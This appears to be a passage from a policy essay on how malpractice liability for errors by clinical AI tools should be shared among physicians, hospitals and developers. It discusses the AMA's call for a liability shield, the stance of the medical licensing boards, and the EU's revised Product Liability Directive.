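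Mandates to use AI vary in how much they restrict physicians, and liability should vary accordingly. A hospital that requires radiologists to open the chest tool on every scan removes their choice of tool but leaves them free to use their own judgment. If it also disciplines them for dismissing the tool's flags, it takes away much of that freedom. A hospital can also apply pressure informally, for example by scheduling so many scans that nobody has time to disagree with the tool. Informal pressure is the most common kind, and a law that covered only written requirements would miss it.

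The insurance demand addresses the risk that moving liability from an insured physician to a startup with no money would leave the patient with a judgment nobody can pay. In some states, a patient can collect the whole award from any defendant who is partly at fault, so the physician's insurer may end up paying the startup's share. Insurers would also want to see error rates before setting a premium, and could scrutinize the evidence closely. Whether the demand protects patients or leads to this scrutiny will depend on how much insurance counts as "adequate".

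### Boards, hospitals, developers and patients

The Federation of State Medical Boards holds physicians ultimately responsible for their use of AI. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told Law360 that under the federation's principles the physician "ought to be solely liable" for harm from these tools, while the AMA believes in shared liability. He overstates the federation's position, because licensing boards discipline physicians and don't award damages. A board could reprimand a radiologist for accepting an AI flag without thinking, while a court makes the developer pay most of the compensation.

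Ehrenfeld's worry still has some merit, because a patient's lawyer could cite the federation's document as evidence of what a competent physician does. Cohen told Law360 he was surprised by how much the document emphasized physicians. He would place some liability on hospital systems that buy or implement AI poorly, and he also pointed to developers.

Hospitals already want vendors to do the monitoring. They have even more reason to resist the AMA's plan for required tools, which would make hospitals liable for products whose workings they can't examine either. But a hospital can at least refuse to buy a product, test it locally, and negotiate the indemnity clause, none of which an individual radiologist can usually do.

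Device makers have mostly argued about regulation, but the Alabama developer's defense suits them well in court. Some have taken a different view of autonomous products. The company behind the eye-screening system IDx-DR has carried malpractice insurance for it, which is reasonable to ask of a developer whose software makes the diagnosis alone.

Patients mainly need a liable party who can pay and a realistic way to prove their case. The AMA's plan helps more with payment than with proof. If a new law shields the physician and the patient can't show a design defect, the patient gets nothing, even if everyone agrees that something went wrong. Disclosing performance data would help a little, but a tool's general error rate doesn't prove what happened in a particular scan. Cohen also expects defendants to blame each other and to have contracts that shift liability among them, and a patient who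 can no longer bring a malpractice claim has one fewer defendant to sue.

BEUC, the European consumer organization, has argued that people harmed by AI shouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) eases that burden without removing it. The directive counts software as a product, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and allows a court to presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It gave member states until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. An American law that protected physicians would be much fairer to patients if it included a similar presumption.

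### Who can prevent the harm?

Liability is meant to compensate injured people and give whoever pays a reason to prevent the next injury. According to Law360, Ehrenfeld would place liability on whoever is best positioned to mitigate the harm. In an interview with TechNation, he said this will often be the developer, the vendor, the implementer or the organization that bought the technology.

Suppose an AI tool that reads chest scans misses cancers on one make of scanner. A developer with pooled results from many hospitals could find the fault in a few weeks of an analyst's time. Radiologists could look for the missed cancers by spending two extra minutes on each scan, but that would take more than 3,300 hours for 100,000 scans, and they would still miss some. Holding radiologists liable for this fault gives them, rather than the developer, the incentive to find it, though the developer is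 better placed to do so. But if the scan belongs to a different patient, or the "nodule" is plainly a nipple shadow, only the radiologist can catch the error in time, and doing so takes seconds.

Liability tied to understanding doesn't account for this difference. A physician who must give a rationale for every output will write one, but it may be no better than what the software displayed, as the experiments on explanations showed. The chart then contains a signed medical reason for a decision the physician couldn't verify. A brief in *JAMA Health Forum*, covered in Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?*, calls the physician's position "no-win" because health systems expect physicians to rely on opaque tools and hold them fully accountable for the results. It warns that the strain could lead to burnout and more errors. A required signature also lets the hospital and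 developer blame the physician, so they have less reason to find out whether the tool works.

Liability tied to outcomes would push the duty towards the organizations that hold the data, but developers can game it too. If they pay for missed cancers but not for needless biopsies, they will make their tools flag more patients. Lowering the chest tool's specificity from 90% to 80% would double its false alarms from 99 to 198 per 1,000 patients, and perhaps catch one more cancer. A rule that protects physicians only when they use a tool "as intended" also rewards developers for writing narrow instructions. If the manual excludes smokers, people with old scars and rushed scans, hardly any patient who needs a chest scan will fall within the intended use.

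I think this evidence best supports dividing liability according to who controls each kind of error. Developers would be liable for faults that appear only across many patients, hospitals for choosing, setting up or staffing the system poorly, and physicians for errors that a competent colleague would have caught with the information and time available. Courts could reach much of this division under existing negligence law. Michelle Mello of Stanford told Medical Brief that courts are well equipped to resolve such issues, but radiologists must decide how to respond to AI flags before the courts have done so.

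In AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, law professor Nicholson Price advises physicians to learn when an algorithm applies and how much to trust its output, and to ask their malpractice insurer exactly how it covers AI.

### Final authority and a liability shield

The AMA wants physicians to make the final clinical decisions and to be protected when decisions based on AI go wrong. Its position statement on the 2025 federal AI action plan calls for physicians to be full partners at every stage of AI's life, including design, governance and surveillance after sale, and for limits on their liability for AI errors. The AMA says that fear of liability makes physicians hesitate to adopt AI. That is a good reason to limit liability only if the tools they hesitate to adopt are useful and well tested.

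The developer in the Alabama case avoided liability because its contract left the final decision to doctors, which is also what the AMA demands. Every policy that insists on the physician's authority gives developers more evidence to cite in court. One panelist in a discussion covered by Medical Economics said that physicians using AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes," which is close to the licensing boards' position that Ehrenfeld criticized.

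The AMA's best answer is that having authority over a decision doesn't mean controlling everything that went into it. A surgeon has final authority in the operating room, but if a properly chosen and fitted artificial hip breaks because of a manufacturing fault, the manufacturer should pay. Nobody thinks surgeons must give up their authority for the manufacturer to be liable. The AMA's framework also leaves physicians with responsibilities, so the AMA isn't asking for complete immunity.

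The comparison works for hidden faults, such as an outdated diagnosis that the software used but didn't show, because a physician can't see them, just as a surgeon can't see a crack inside the metal. It works badly for the recommendation itself, because the physician is there to judge whether it suits the patient. If physicians aren't answerable for that judgment, the AMA loses much of its argument for reserving it to them.

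"Used as intended" could resolve this, depending on how lawmakers define it. The chest tool is intended to help a radiologist who also reads the scan. Under that definition, a radiologist who accepted its flags without looking at the scan would get no protection, while one who read the scan carefully, knew the tool's published weaknesses and was still misled would be protected. The AMA could then consistently ask for both authority and protection. The protection would be modest, mostly sparing careful physicians the lawsuit, because a radiologist who read the scan with reasonable care would already have a good defense to negligence. If lawmakers instead define intended use as following the developer's instructions for operating the software, a physician could approve every output unread and still be protected. The AMA would then be claiming authority for physicians without requiring them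 to exercise it.
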